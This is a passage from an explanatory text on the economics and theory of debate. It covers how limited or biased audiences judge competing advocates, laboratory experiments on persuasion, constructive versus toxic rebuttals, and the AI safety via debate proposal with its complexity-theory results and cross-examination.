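The order is random, so debater 1 expects to score +0.2. This is exactly how far debater 2's answer lies outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The same calculation works for any pair of answers, because an answer inside the range has distances to the two ends that add up to the width of the range, while an answer outside it has distances that add up to more. In general:

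debater 1's expected score = (debater 2's distance from the range) − (debater 1's distance from the range)

Any answer inside the range is therefore a dominant strategy, provided both debaters then argue as well as they can. Within the range, debaters gain nothing by choosing an answer closer to the truth, so the worst error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range.

### How many arguments are enough?

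If the question depends on at most N features, each debater alone has time to reveal them all. Whoever gains from the truth can then make the audience certain of it. Both ends of the range equal the true answer, so the debate is always right.

Many questions need less time than this. For example, whether side 1 has a majority of five facts depends on all five, but the side that is right can prove it with three. Suppose the state is (1,1,2,2,2). If each debater gets only one or two arguments, a literal audience ends at 1/2. If each gets three, debater 2 proves facts 3, 4 and 5, and the audience reaches the right answer.

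Other questions require the full number. Kovařík and Carey show that if a question depends on N+1 features, the error in the worst state can be 1, the largest possible. For another question that depends on N+1 features, the average error is 1/2.

### Questions that are harder to prove than to deny

Suppose the bridge has three cables and is safe only if all three are sound. The audience thinks each cable is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so it starts by giving the bridge a 1/8 chance of being safe. In fact, all three are sound. Each debater has one argument.

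The debater pushing the belief up reveals one sound cable. The debater pushing it down talks about the colour of the railings. Two cables remain unknown, so the audience's final belief is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The order makes no difference, so the low end and the high end are both 1/4. Both debaters answer 1/4, but the true answer is 1, so the error is 3/4.

With K cables and N arguments each, where K is larger than N, the debater pushing up can show that N cables are sound, which leaves:

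final belief = (1/2)^(K − N)

With ten cables and five arguments for each debater, the audience thinks there is about a 3% chance that the bridge is safe. Each additional argument only doubles that probability, so extra time helps little until the end. Even after nine arguments, the probability would be only 50%.

In this example, having one more cable than the audience has patience to check produces an error of 1/2. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by letting each feature take any value between 0 and 1 and making the answer yes only if every feature equals 1. The audience considers that so unlikely that its belief stays at 0 until it has seen the last feature. Less extreme versions come close to the same error. If each cable had only a 1% chance of being sound, leaving one unchecked would make the audience only 1% confident that a safe bridge was safe.

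These large errors occur in only one state, the one where every cable is sound. If any cable is faulty, the debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe reveals it, and the audience correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe. With three cables and one argument each, the average error over all eight states is therefore only 3/32, or about 9%.

That average applies to an audience that starts with the right probabilities. Kovařík and Carey warn that the same failures might become the norm with a biased judge. Suppose the true chance that each cable is sound is 90%, but the audience believes it is 10%. About 73% of bridges are then safe, but after one argument from each debater, the audience gives every safe bridge only a 1% chance of being safe.

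### Questions whose answer flips with every argument

Suppose a hall light has several switches and is on when an odd number of them are up, so that flipping any switch turns the light on or off. Logicians call this rule *exclusive or*, or XOR. If you know the positions of all the switches but one, and that one is equally likely to be up or down, you still know nothing about whether the light is on.

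A literal audience's belief stays at 1/2 until it knows the position of every switch. There are three switches, and each debater gets two arguments. Together they could reveal every switch, but neither can do so alone, and either can keep the audience at 1/2 by talking about something else. So both answer 1/2, and the error is 1/2 in every state. The average error is higher than in the bridge example, where most states had no error.

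If the audience thinks that switches are rarely up, it becomes confident and keeps changing its mind. Suppose each of three switches has a 1% chance of being up, and all three are up, so the light is on. The audience starts out 3% sure that the light is on. After it learns that one switch is up, its belief jumps to 98%, because it expects the other two to be down. After the second switch, its belief falls to 1%. After the third, it rises to 100%.

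When each debater makes only one argument, the last speaker nearly decides the result, even though every argument is true and the audience applies Bayes' rule correctly. Optimal answers range from 0.03 to 0.98, so a debater who says the light is almost certainly off plays as well as one who says it is almost certainly on.

### Distractions

Some arguments are easy to raise but slow to answer. Suppose a case depends on a witness. A conviction for perjury would ruin their testimony, unless a higher court had overturned the conviction. The audience thinks there is a 1% chance that the witness was convicted, and a 1% chance that any such conviction was overturned, so it starts with a 99% belief that the witness is usable. When debater 2 reveals a conviction, that belief drops to 1%. Debater 1 then has to use an argument to show that the court overturned it, which raises the belief to 100%.

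In this exchange, each side has used one argument and the audience's view has barely changed. That still helps debater 2 if debater 1 needed the time for something else. Kovařík and Carey describe two ways to strengthen the tactic. Debater 2 can raise many such problems, or raise one that takes several arguments to answer. If debater 1's main case needs three arguments, and there are five possible problems that each take four arguments to answer, debater 2 can use five arguments to keep debater 1 busy for 20.

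The earlier guarantee still holds, but the debate has to be much longer because the problems and their answers all count as features the question depends on. This example has 28 such features, compared with three in the main case.

One suggested remedy is to hold a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly. But Kovařík and Carey admit that this second debate may be even harder to judge than the original question.

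### Does swapping the speakers reveal a failing debate?

In the model, if both debaters' answers lie inside the range, whoever speaks last scores the difference between the two answers. With answers of 0.6 and 0.4 and a range from 0.3 to 0.7, either debater would score +0.2 by speaking last. This last-mover advantage is at most the width of the range.

A wide range also means a large error in the worst case, because both ends are optimal answers and the truth can't be close to both. If the range is 0.95 wide, as with the rarely used switches, at least one optimal answer is wrong by 0.475 or more. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest running the debate in both orders as a test. If the scores change a lot, the debate is probably not leading to the truth.

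But the test can miss serious failures. Order makes no difference for the safe bridge, where the error is 3/4, or for the evenly balanced switches, where the error is 1/2. It also makes no difference for the five facts in the state (1,1,2,2,2), where one argument from each debater leaves the audience at 1/2. The test depends on the debaters giving different answers. If both say 0.5, swapping them changes nothing, however wide the range is.

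Randomising the order makes the game fair to the debaters, but doesn't bring the audience closer to the truth. If the debaters know the order before they choose their answers, the last speaker does best by choosing either end of the range with equal probability, while the first speaker hedges by answering near the middle. The last speaker's extreme answer then wins by half the width of the range on average.

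Speaking last never hurts in feature debate, but this result depends on how the audience updates its beliefs. Kovařík and Carey note that going first may help in real debates, because an opening argument can frame everything that follows. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) predicts a clear first-mover advantage when speakers offer a listener competing causal explanations. In one example, a business school and an employer each offer an employee an explanation, and the school can get its preferred one accepted only if it speaks first. Going first also makes persuasion easier, and may leave the listener less receptive to later explanations. An earlier model by Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggested instead that the last speaker has the advantage. If swapping the speaking order changes the outcome, that is therefore a warning sign, but the direction of the change doesn't show which answer is right.

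### When a short debate gets close to the truth

Kovařík and Carey found two kinds of question on which short debates do better. In the first, the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the witnesses whose testimony multiplied the odds earlier. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the final belief is:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + debater 1's N strongest pieces − debater 2's N strongest pieces

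The order of the evidence doesn't matter, so the low end and the high end are the same, and there is a single optimal answer. The error depends on what the debaters leave out. Suppose side 1 has four pieces of evidence, which multiply its odds by 16, 4, 4 and 2, and side 2 has two pieces, which divide those odds by 8 and 2. If the audience starts at even odds and each side presents its two strongest pieces, the audience ends at (16 × 4)/(8 × 2) = 4 to 1, or 80%. All the evidence together would give 32 to 1, or 97%. The audience underestimates side 1 because it hears only half of that side's evidence.

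If each debater presents its strongest pieces first, the audience can also limit how wrong it can be. Suppose it knows in this example that two of the six pieces are missing. A missing piece for side 1 can multiply the odds by at most 4, since side 1 has already shown a piece of that strength and would have shown a stronger one first. Likewise, a missing piece for side 2 can divide the odds by at most 2. The true odds must therefore lie between 1 to 1 and 64 to 1.

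The same reasoning can end a debate early. Suppose one debater answered 1 and the other 0, the odds stand at 64 to 1 for the first, and the second has three arguments left. If the second debater's latest argument only halved the odds, three more can bring them down to 8 to 1 at best, which isn't enough to change the winner.

However, a limit of N arguments each treats rare and common evidence alike. Suppose each side has 100 studies of a policy's effect. In both sets, 20 studies put the effect at 9 and 80 put it at 4, so the average is 5. If each side may present ten studies, one presents ten 9s and the other ten 4s. An audience that averages what it sees gets 6.5.

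Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, propose a different way to ration the audience's attention. Each study gets a fixed share in advance, which is lost if the study's owner withholds it. One side now presents its 20 studies with a result of 9, and the other presents its 80 with a result of 4. The average is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5, which is correct even though the audience never asks how anyone selected the studies. If the two sides get equal shares, this result holds in the limit of many studies, provided both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. Somebody also has to register the studies before the results are known.

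Kovařík and Carey's second favourable case covers questions on which no single feature matters too much. The answer varies by at most L across all possible states. The first feature can account for at most half of L, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on. Each argument in this case reveals only one binary digit of a feature, which halves the interval in which the feature can lie.

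Suppose a debater who wants the audience to learn the truth has three arguments, and uses two on the first feature and one on the second. The remaining uncertainty is at most:

- L/2 × 1/4 = L/8 from the first feature,
- L/4 × 1/2 = L/8 from the second,
- L/4 from all the others together.

These add up to L/2. Whatever the opponent does, the audience's belief can't be further than that from the truth. Kovařík and Carey state the general limit on the error as:

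error ≤ L / 2^⌊√N⌋

The brackets mean the square root is rounded down. With 100 arguments each, the error is at most L/1,024, even if the question depends on infinitely many features. For short debates, the formula gives a slightly lower bound than its proof supports. With four arguments each, it gives L/4, but four digits can reduce the uncertainty only to about 0.44L. The proof supports the formula once each debater has about 50 arguments.

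The bridge example differs from this second kind of question because a single unseen cable can change the answer from yes to no, whereas here the unseen features can change the answer only a little.

### What if the audience asks why a debater chose a feature?

All three kinds of failure depend heavily on literal updating.

In the bridge example, a strategic audience would notice that the debater pushing down talked about the railings. If a cable were faulty, that debater could win by revealing it and would lose by talking about the railings, so the audience can conclude that no cable is faulty and the bridge is safe. The audience then gets all eight states right after one argument from each side, and would with 100 cables too.

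This requires the debater to know about any fault and be able to prove it, the same requirement that caused trouble in Shin's model. If the debater could find a fault in only half of the unsafe bridges, failing to name one would raise the audience's belief that the bridge is safe from 1/8 to just 2/9, before the audience considers the other debater's argument.

The light-switch example takes more planning, because no single switch proves whether the light is on. But an audience can make the choice of switch informative by announcing a rule. Suppose there are three switches, each equally likely to be up or down. Debater 1 argues that the light is on, debater 2 argues that it is off, and each may reveal one switch.

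| Debater 1 reveals | Debater 2 wins by revealing | Debater 1 wins only if the switches are |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 is up | Switch 2 is up, or switch 3 is up | up, down, down |
| Switch 2 is up | Switch 1 is up, or switch 3 is up | down, up, down |
| Switch 3 is up | Switch 1 is down, or switch 2 is down | up, up, up |
| Switch 1 is down | Switch 2 is up, or switch 3 is down | down, down, up |

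Any other opening loses. The last column contains exactly the states in which the light is on, so the verdict is always right. A literal audience that heard the same two arguments would still put the probability that the light is on at 1/2.

With many switches, it is easier to let debater 1 state the position of every switch without proof, and then let debater 2 disprove one of these claims if it can. Lipman and Seppi's result relies on the same kind of claim and refutation. This works for any question about features that the audience can check, as long as debater 1 can't change its claims afterwards. So an audience that only has patience for a fixed number of proofs limits the debate much less if debaters may also make unproved claims.

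Distractions are harder to remove. If the witness's conviction still stands, debater 2 can reveal the conviction and then reveal that no court has overturned it. A strategic audience can therefore ignore any conviction unless debater 2 takes the second step. The audience can do the same when the answer has several parts, because debater 2 needs to show only that one part is missing. But if debater 2 can make just one argument, the audience can't infer anything from the missing second step, and the distraction may still succeed.

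Some of the favourable results hold however the audience updates its beliefs. If a debater reveals every feature that matters, a rational audience will reach the truth whatever it assumes about the debaters' motives. The result is equally secure for questions on which no single feature matters too much, because either debater can rule out every state whose answer is far from the true one. This keeps the audience's final belief within the limit.

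The range of optimal answers is less robust. Its two ends are derived by assuming that the audience's belief depends only on which features it has seen. A strategic audience's belief also depends on what it expected each debater to reveal, so the ends may move and speaking last may no longer help. The formula for independent evidence has the same weakness. For example, if a debater started presenting irrelevant evidence, a strategic audience would conclude that the debater had nothing better left.

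Laboratory evidence suggests that people fall between the two kinds of audience. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a sender drew lettered balls from a red or yellow urn and could show some of them to a receiver. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more for a higher estimate. The letter A made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one, so a literal receiver who saw a single A would estimate 0.82.

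Receivers gave that estimate on average when the sender had drawn only one ball. When the sender had drawn 50 and could show one, their average estimate fell to 0.64. They allowed for the sender's choice, but not enough. Even a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time. An A still carried some information, because some senders were reluctant to mislead. Given how senders actually behaved, Farina and colleagues estimated that receivers should have lowered their estimates by about 26 points for messages of the same quality. Receivers lowered them by only 17.

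These receivers heard one sender and no opponent, so the experiment doesn't show how they would judge a debate. If they discounted a debater's silence in the same partial way, they would give the safe bridge a probability between the literal audience's 1/4 and the strategic audience's 1.

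## What if listeners differ, or one side can blur the other's evidence?

In the earlier models, a proof that fact 1 favours side 1 means the same thing to everyone who hears it. Moral and political arguments often affect listeners differently. A debater who argues against abortion because human life outweighs every other right may convince listeners who share that premise but make others surer that they disagree, so even the debater's best argument can lose some support.

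### When a failed argument backfires

Dickson, Hafer and Landa modelled this risk in *Rules of Debate* (2008), later published as *Learning from Debate* (2015). In their model, different positions suit different listeners, and each listener discovers their best one by finding out which arguments convince them. Truth wins if every listener finds their own best position.

In the laboratory version, a listener picks a number from 0 to 10. The listener's best number is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and nobody knows which. One debater wants the listener to pick 0, and the other wants 10. Each person's payoff is 100 minus the squared distance between the number picked and the number they want.

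Each debater can make one argument or stay silent. The argument for 10 convinces a listener whose best number is 10 and fails with a listener whose best number is 0. A listener who knows which argument failed learns that the other number is best, so a failure is as informative as a success. A listener who can't tell which argument failed learns nothing and does best to pick 5.

The table gives a debater's average payoff when both decide simultaneously whether to argue.

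| | Opponent stays silent | Opponent argues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed arguments uninformative: argue | 87.5 | 50 |
| Failed arguments uninformative: stay silent | 75 | 37.5 |
| Failed arguments informative: argue | 50 | 50 |
| Failed arguments informative: stay silent | 75 | 50 |

When failed arguments are uninformative, arguing is a dominant strategy. A debater who argues alone gets 100 if the argument succeeds and 75 if it fails. Both debaters therefore argue and the listener learns the truth, although each debater would prefer that both stay silent. When failed arguments are informative, a debater who argues alone gets either 100 or 0. Silence is never worse than arguing in this case and is sometimes better, so both stay silent and the listener learns nothing.

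Between these extremes, suppose the listener recognises a failed argument with probability *q*. Arguing against a silent opponent is then worth 87.5 − 37.5*q*, which is more than 75 only if *q* is below 1/3. When *q* is above 1/3 but below 1, it is an equilibrium for both debaters to argue and also for both to stay silent.

A right of reply makes silence more likely. Suppose the debaters take turns until neither wants to add anything. If the first argument fails, the opponent knows the listener is on its side and replies. The first speaker should therefore expect the listener to learn everything, which is worth 50 on average, compared with 75 for silence. Dickson and colleagues proved that nobody argues under this rule, however informative failed arguments are. In Krishna and Morgan's model, by contrast, a chance of rebuttal made full revelation possible.

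If the debate has a fixed end, the last speaker can argue without risking a reply. In this example, both debaters then argue if *q* is below 1/3, and neither does if it is above. When one position is more likely than the other to suit listeners, the speaking order can also determine who argues.

All of this depends on the debaters preferring a compromise to a gamble. Because their payoffs fall with the square of the distance, both prefer a sure 5 to an even gamble between 0 and 10. If payoffs fell in proportion to the distance, the gamble would be just as good, and the debaters would have no reason to prefer silence.

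### What happened in the laboratory

Dickson and colleagues ran this game with 165 people, almost all of them undergraduates, at a large American university. Each person played 20 rounds, in groups of three that changed every round. The experimenters made failed arguments informative in some sessions by telling the listener which debater had sent each message, and uninformative in others by withholding this. They also varied whether debaters spoke simultaneously or in open-ended turns. Each session used one of the four resulting combinations throughout.

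The table shows how often debaters argued. For open-ended debates, it counts only the first speaker's first decision.

| Treatment | Predicted | First five rounds | Last five rounds | Listeners who could work out their best number, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative failures, simultaneous | 100% | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| Uninformative failures, open-ended | 0% | 51% | 20% | 43% |
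| Informative failures, simultaneous | 0% | 51% | 13% | 24% |
| Informative failures, open-ended | 0% | 47% | 27% | 38% |

In the three treatments where the model predicts silence, debaters argued less as they gained experience. They also replied when it made sense to. When failures were uninformative, the second speaker argued 90% of the time after the first speaker's argument failed and 12% of the time after it succeeded.

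Debaters departed most clearly from the model in the first row, where a third stayed silent throughout even though arguing was their dominant strategy. In questionnaires afterwards, many said they had wanted to be fair, since mutual silence gives all three people 75 tokens. One wrote that they had chosen a "false sense of moral superiority" over 25 extra tokens.

Fairness may not be the whole explanation. Everyone was a debater in some rounds and a listener in others. The three payoffs average 67 if both debaters argue and 75 if both stay silent. Everyone would therefore have earned more over the session if debaters had generally stayed silent, even though any single debater could gain by arguing.

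Some listeners compromised too. After an argument convinced them, 82% picked their best number, and most of the others picked 5 or a number between 5 and their best number. A listener whose best number is 0 loses only 9 tokens by picking 3, while the losing debater gains 51.

When debaters spoke simultaneously, listeners who could learn from failed arguments ended up knowing less than those who couldn't, because the debaters told them less. *Cognition and Strategy*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that some people draw no conclusion from an argument that fails to convince them. If debaters think enough listeners are like this, the model predicts that both will argue, unless the debate is open-ended. In an open-ended debate, the threat of a reply keeps both silent whatever the listeners are like.

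### Why the right to restart a debate matters

When a group has to vote, the debaters can lose the option of compromise. In *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, Hafer and Landa (2015) studied a legislature that chooses among several policies by a series of majority votes, each between two options. In their example, the options are tax rates of 18%, 25% and 38%. The legislature first votes between 18% and 38%, then between the winner and 25%. One debater wants high taxes and the other low taxes.

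The only new argument left is about how a higher rate would affect firms that oppose trade unions. It might move the majority towards either extreme. Without this argument, 38% would beat 18% in the first vote and then lose to 25%.

Suppose the rules allow debate only before the first vote. Both debaters prefer a sure 25% to a gamble between 18% and 38%, so neither raises the argument.

Now suppose either debater can restart the debate before the second vote. If nobody has raised the argument by then, the choice is between 38% and 25%, and the high-tax debater is about to lose, so they have a strong reason to raise it. The low-tax debater foresees this and raises the argument at the start, because 18% is still available before the first vote, and no second debate is needed.

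Hafer and Landa proved that, with more than two options, only a right to debate before every vote guarantees an equilibrium in which every argument that could change the result is made before the first vote. That right provides the guarantee for any set of options, any order of voting and any of the speaking rules they considered. With only two options, a single debate is enough, because whoever is about to lose always gains by arguing further. A series of votes eventually comes down to two options, and the right to reopen debate lets the debaters' expectations about that last vote affect what they say before the first.

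This is why open-ended debate brings out the arguments here but suppressed them in the previous model, where the listener could always settle on 5. In this model, the last vote forces a choice in which one debater has nothing to lose by speaking.

The guarantee is limited because the same rules can have other equilibria in which less information comes out. Voters who are indifferent between two options may vote either way, and Hafer and Landa select the equilibria in which the most information comes out. They also claim that the speaking rules affect how much comes out in a single debate. Their example wrongly treats 1/2 as closer to 1/3 than 1/4 is, but the main result doesn't depend on it. In a simpler case with the options 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, a single debate can fail because both debaters stay silent to protect the middle option.

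Allowing debate before some votes but not others gives power to whoever sets the agenda. For example, if there is no debate before the last vote, the chair can leave a far-left and a far-right option until the end. Both extremes are then still available alongside a moderate favourite at the last opportunity to speak, so both debaters may prefer to say nothing.

### Replies that add evidence and replies that add noise

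So far, a debater could answer evidence only with more evidence, even if some of it was a distraction. But a debater can also attack the opponent's evidence, or the person presenting it, until the audience is unsure how to interpret the evidence. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares these two kinds of reply. A *constructive* reply adds information to what the first debater has revealed, while a *toxic* reply adds noise that blurs it for the audience.

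In their model, an accuser speaks first and a respondent answers. Without knowing the truth, each chooses in advance how it will gather and present evidence, for example by hiring experts whose findings it can't control. The respondent sees the accuser's plan before choosing its own, and the audience knows both plans and applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose an accusation has a 30% chance of being true, and the audience decides for the accuser if it thinks the accusation is at least 50% likely to be true. Each debater wants only to win. If the accuser were alone, it could commission an investigation that reports guilt in every true case and in three out of seven false ones. The chance of such a report is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these reports would be correct, which is just enough to persuade the audience, so the accuser would win 60% of the time.

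With constructive replies, the respondent can commission a second investigation that identifies the false cases among those reports. The accuser then wins only the 30% of cases in which the accusation is true, so the verdict is always right. The accuser would win the same 30% by revealing the whole truth, and it gains nothing by holding anything back.

With toxic replies, the accuser might hope to make up for the noise by disclosing more. But suppose it commissions a perfect investigation, and the respondent's noise reverses a share *e* of the reports. After hearing a report of guilt, the audience believes:

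P(accusation true | report of guilt) = 0.3(1 − *e*) / (0.3(1 − *e*) + 0.7*e*)

This falls below 1/2 once *e* exceeds 30%, and at 50% the report carries no information. The respondent can therefore always win, which makes the verdict wrong in the 30% of cases where the accusation is true.

If the accusation instead has a 70% chance of being true, the accuser starts as the favourite and discloses nothing, so the respondent has no evidence to blur. The audience always decides for the accuser and is again wrong 30% of the time.

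The accuser chooses the best outcome for itself among those the respondent wouldn't want to change. These are outcomes informative enough that the respondent gains nothing by adding more, if replies are constructive, or vague enough that it gains nothing by blurring them further, if replies are toxic. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk proved that, whatever the audience believed at the start, a zero-sum debate always has an equilibrium in which constructive replies reveal everything, and one in which toxic replies reveal nothing. In those equilibria, the speaking order makes no difference.

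### When the debaters care about their share of support

Political parties may care how many people support them as well as whether they win. The key factor is then how a small shift in support affects each party.

| How the parties value support | With constructive replies | With toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| One party's loss is always in the same proportion to the other's gain | The audience learns everything | The audience learns nothing |
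| Gaining support matters relatively more to the smaller party | The audience usually learns something | The audience learns nothing |
| Gaining support matters relatively more to the larger party | The audience learns everything, under some conditions on the parties' preferences and the spread of opinion | The audience usually doesn't learn everything |

The exceptions are debates in which both parties agree about what the audience should know. Typically, constructive replies reveal nothing only if both parties prefer that to every alternative, and toxic replies reveal everything only if both parties prefer that. Toxic replies never leave the audience better informed than constructive ones, except possibly when each party does equally well under either kind of reply.

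Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk associate the second row with democracies and the third with authoritarian regimes, where a ruling party gains a lot by crushing a small opposition. They suggest this may be why such regimes prefer to discredit opponents or shut them down. They offer no data for this. A party in a democracy that needs a large majority to change the constitution might also value extra support most when it is already ahead.

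The parties may also want to hide something together but be unable to. Suppose the state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Half the citizens support the accuser if they expect the number to be above 1/3, and the other half if they expect it to be above 2/3. Each party's payoff is the square of its share of support, so it gets 1 if everyone supports it, 1/4 if half do and 0 if no one does.

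If the citizens learn the exact number, each party's average support is (0 + 1/4 + 1)/3 = 5/12. If they learn only whether it is above or below 1/2, each party wins all of them half the time, for an average of 1/2. Both parties prefer the second arrangement, but constructive replies undermine it. When the citizens hear "above 1/2", the respondent has no support, but it can win back half of them whenever it can show that the number is below 2/3. The accuser can then do no better than reveal everything.

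### What this implies for moderators

These results support moderation that stops debaters from blurring evidence, but they don't show how to recognise blurring. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk ask who would decide what counts as toxic, and call state regulation "a scary proposition in practice". They hope competition between online platforms will help, and point to audio networks such as Clubhouse, where moderators let one person speak at a time and could ban people for toxic arguments.

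Tone is a poor test of whether an attack on evidence helps the audience, because a polite debater can confuse people and a harsh attack on a witness may be true and useful. If the respondent proves that the accuser's investigator invented some results, the audience learns which reports to ignore. A vague charge that investigators can't be trusted gives the audience no way to separate good reports from bad ones. A moderator could allow attacks on evidence but require debaters to state exactly what is wrong and let the audience check it. The moderator could also keep the original evidence in view so the audience can return to it after the reply.

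This matters even more if the audience doesn't reason as carefully as the model assumes. In the example, the respondent has to make more than 30% of the reports wrong. An audience that takes accusations at face value would give the same verdict if it believed 31% were wrong, even if every report was accurate.

Banning toxic replies won't help if both debaters would rather the audience stayed uninformed. In the laboratory game, both preferred a sure 5 to a gamble, and open-ended debate led towards silence even though nobody could add noise. A moderator could try removing the middle option and asking for a decision between the other two, since one debater would then be losing and would have a reason to speak.

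## Can an audience judge a question it could never work out alone?

If a moderator makes debaters state exactly what is wrong with a piece of evidence and lets the audience check that claim, the audience doesn't have to follow everything else. Irving and colleagues built their case for AI debate on this idea. The audiences in the economic models would reach the right verdict by themselves if they knew all the facts. But an audience supervising an advanced AI system might have all the facts and still be unable to work out the answer, because the reasoning takes more steps than any person could follow.

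"AI safety via debate" gives the example of somebody asking where to go on holiday. Debater 1 says Alaska and debater 2 says Bali, which sounds warmer. Debater 1 replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and debater 2 replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or the hundreds of other destinations, because each statement has to deal only with the one before it. The debate therefore follows a single path through all the arguments they could have made. A debater who leaves the path loses. If debater 1 had answered Bali by suggesting Hawaii, for example, it would have admitted that Bali beats Alaska.

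### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 64. The answer is 18, but debater 1 says 19. Debater 2 asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong, and debater 2 picks a wrong one. Debater 1 then has to split that half in the same way. The debate might go as follows.

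| Range in dispute | Debater 1's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33 to 64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49 to 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 57 to 64 | 3 | 2 |
| 57 to 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 57 to 58 | 1 | 0 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, debater 1 has to defend the claim that 57 is prime, which is false because 57 = 3 × 19. The audience only has to check the additions and that one claim. If debater 1 had told the truth, every count would have been right, and debater 2 would have had nothing to attack.

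Doubling the range adds only one more split. A debate over all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 splits, although no computer could test that many numbers one by one. Irving and colleagues use the same method for long calculations. Debater 1 states the result and what the calculation looked like halfway through, and debater 2 picks the half that contains a mistake. They repeat this with that half until they are disagreeing about a single step.

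### What the second debater adds

Suppose debater 1 claims to have an argument that survives every objection. Debater 1 can open with argument A or argument B. Debater 2 has two possible objections to each, and debater 1 has two possible replies to each objection. The debate can therefore go in eight ways, and the audience can judge any one of them after hearing it.

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 objects with | Debater 1 gives reply 1 | Debater 1 gives reply 2 |
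|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | Objection 1 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Argument A | Objection 2 | Fails | Fails |
| Argument B | Objection 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Argument B | Objection 2 | Succeeds | Fails |

Argument A loses to objection 2, but debater 1 has a successful reply to every objection to argument B. If both debaters play perfectly, debater 1 opens with B and wins, and the audience hears only one of the eight exchanges.

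Suppose that both replies to objection 2 fail for argument B as well. Debater 1's claim is then false, and debater 2 wins with objection 2 whichever argument debater 1 opens with. But if debater 1 were the only adviser, it could present argument A, raise objection 1 itself and give the successful reply, and the audience would never hear about objection 2.

To be safe, the audience would have to demand a reply to every possible objection. That takes only two exchanges here, but it would take 2¹⁰⁰ if debater 2 had 100 turns with two options each. With a perfect opponent present, the audience can still decide after hearing one exchange.

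### From NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues state this advantage in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size. They replace the human audience with a fast computer program, where "fast" means the same as in the earlier definition of NP. P is the class of problems that such a program can solve without help.

A single unopposed adviser extends this to NP, because the program only has to check the adviser's solution. For example, an adviser can show that a school has a timetable without clashes by presenting one, even if the audience could never have found it. But if no such timetable exists, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of that.

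PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every proposed solution in turn, reusing the same memory. It also includes perfect play in games such as Go, if the rules limit the number of moves.

| Statements in the debate | What the audience can settle | Class |
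|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the question passes a fast check | P |
| One, by debater 1 | Whether some statement *x* passes the check | NP |
| Two | Whether some *x* passes the check whatever *y* debater 2 answers | Σ₂P, a class that includes NP |
| A number that grows with the question | Whether some *x* exists such that, for every *y*, some further *x* exists, and so on | PSPACE |

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters and enough turns, a fast audience can settle any problem in PSPACE. The number of turns must grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The proof uses a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of alternating choices like the one in the last row. These debates can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by going through the possible debates one branch at a time and reusing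 its memory.

Computer scientists widely suspect that PSPACE is larger than NP but haven't proved it. Even whether NP is larger than P was still open in late November 2026. At that time, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of the claim that NP is larger than P, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem suggests that the audience's ability needn't limit what debate can achieve, but it assumes the audience never makes a mistake in the small check at the end.

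They test that assumption with a thought experiment about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the audience has never studied. Debater 1 says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute until they agree on three statements about objects called functors and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is may still be able to check that step. Debater 1 can't move on to another lemma, because it said this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and they left the question of whether people can judge such steps reliably to experiments.

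### Making a debater commit to its whole argument

Splitting a dispute in half works only if the debaters can say precisely what they are claiming. A team at OpenAI found in 2019 that people debating physics problems had difficulty doing this. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

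The trick is that "the iceberg" is ambiguous. The dishonest debater could say it meant only the ice when the honest one disputed that the iceberg displaces more water, and the ice and the air together when the honest one disputed that the tub overflows. Explaining the ambiguity took more text than the debate allowed.

The team's solution was cross-examination. The honest debater may question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the original claim, and show the answer to the audience. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument was attacked later. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can accept that the ice displaces more water and point out that this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it says that the air counts too, the honest debater can reply that the air escapes and doesn't sink. If different copies give different answers, the honest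 debater can show the contradiction.

A developer can easily make such a copy of an AI system by running the same model again without the later messages. For people, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room to answer the same questions, but they hadn't tried it.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which a proposed solution can be exponentially long. The audience could never read all of such a solution, but it can read the few parts on which the debaters disagree.

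### Cross-examination on a small circuit

If a debater's earlier copies answer every question consistently, their answers are equivalent to a whole argument written out in advance. In a simpler form of cross-examination, the debater actually writes out its whole argument in advance. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output.

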